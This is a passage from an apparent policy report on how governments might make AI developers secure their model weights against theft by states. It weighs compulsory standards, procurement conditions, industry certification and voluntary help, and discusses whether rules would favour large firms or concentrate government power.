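| Compulsory government standards | Highest | Slowest, because it needs a law and a new institute | Inspections, audits and break-in tests by the government |
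| Authorisation for federal use | Medium, and only for companies that sell to the government | Faster, because it extends an existing programme for cloud services | Regular audits by outside assessors |
| Industry certification | Low | Depends on rivals agreeing on rules | Outside audits, which an industry committee reviews |
| Self-regulation with government help | Lowest | Can start at once | No general check |

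Compulsory standards are the only one of the four approaches that Mitch and colleagues expect to defend against states. The law would apply to every high-risk developer, so a company could not avoid it by giving up government contracts. Inspectors could check a company's security in person instead of relying on its own account, and could suspend its operations if it refused to fix a serious weakness. Compulsory standards also solve the race problem, because a developer that slows down for security knows that its American rivals have to do the same. The new institute would first have to compete with the companies it inspects to hire people who understand both AI clusters and espionage.

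Federal authorisation could come sooner because the government would only be setting conditions for its own purchases. For example, it could refuse to buy from any developer that hadn't passed an SL3 audit. But a developer might ignore the scheme and keep its other customers if the requirements cost more than the contracts are worth. An authorisation might also cover only the systems that serve federal agencies, and so exclude a research cluster that holds the company's best unreleased model.

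Industry certification would bring in people who know how AI companies work, and Mitch and colleagues think companies may follow rules more willingly if they helped write them. But the same companies have an interest in rules they can already meet. If five developers wrote the standard and four were below SL4, they would be unlikely to require SL4. A public register of certified companies would still give customers and investors more information than they have now.

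The current American approach is roughly to offer government help without compulsory rules. The government can provide things no company can buy, such as warnings from intelligence agencies, access to government vetting, and simulated attacks by people who know how states operate. Developers also have less reason to hide weaknesses from a helper than from an inspector who could fine them. But help reaches only the companies that want it, and Mitch and colleagues expect uneven results.

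The government could start by offering help and setting purchasing conditions while it works on a compulsory standard. SL3 is the obvious place to begin, since the controls already exist and RAND thinks a company can phase them in within a year. Making SL5 compulsory would be premature while its standard is an incomplete draft that nobody has tested in a working facility.

### Would rules entrench the largest developers?

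Security has large fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. A programme costing $500 million a year would take less than 1 per cent of the revenue of a company with $67 billion in sales, but nearly all the revenue of one that had only just passed California's threshold. Strict rules could therefore leave the market to a few very large companies, which might support the rules for that reason. Mitch and colleagues list barriers for small firms among the risks of government intervention.

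Regulators try to make requirements proportionate to both the risk and what a company can manage, but these two aims can conflict. A start-up with 50 employees might train a model as dangerous as one from a company with 5,000, and a spy would prefer to steal it from the start-up. An exemption based on revenue spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it also helps thieves identify easier targets.

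It makes more sense to base the rules on what the model can do. The EU code exempts a small developer from the security commitment if its model is weaker than an open-weight model. Since the best open-weight models are only about three to seven months behind the frontier, this exempts most small companies. A small company with an exceptional model would still face the full cost, but it could rent space in a secure facility shared by several developers, or get public money towards its own. Large companies would keep some advantage, which may be acceptable for the few most dangerous models but not for the whole industry.

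### Would government involvement concentrate power?

A government that decides who may use the most capable models gains power over the companies and possibly over its opponents. The June export controls are a good reason to take this seriously, because one official's unpublished letter led a company to switch off its main products worldwide. There was no public hearing, and no published standard that the company had failed to meet. Just Security notes that the Defense Department had named Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and that some people suspected the government of singling it out.

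Giving agencies greater access to models also creates a conflict of interest. The America First Policy Institute calls models as good at hacking as Mythos 5 "must-haves" for the national security agencies. An agency that sees every new model first can use it to protect hospitals, but it can also collect software flaws for its own operations. If the same agency inspects the developers, it has a reason to be lenient with a company that gives it useful tools.

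If the government were left out, power would still not be spread widely, because the companies alone would decide who gets their best models and how well to guard them. A foreign state that stole one would have power that American voters and courts could not limit. An inspector doesn't need to use the model or see the weights to check door locks, access records and two-person approvals. Congress could give that job to a civilian body and keep it separate from the agencies that want the models for hacking.

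Published criteria would also make abuse harder. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could use an existing export category for emerging technologies to announce which technical abilities concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold in advance. A company that believed an official had misused the rules could then show a court what the rules were. Neither measure would stop a government willing to ignore the courts, and a developer that depends on the government for vetting, intelligence and data-centre permits might hesitate to sue.
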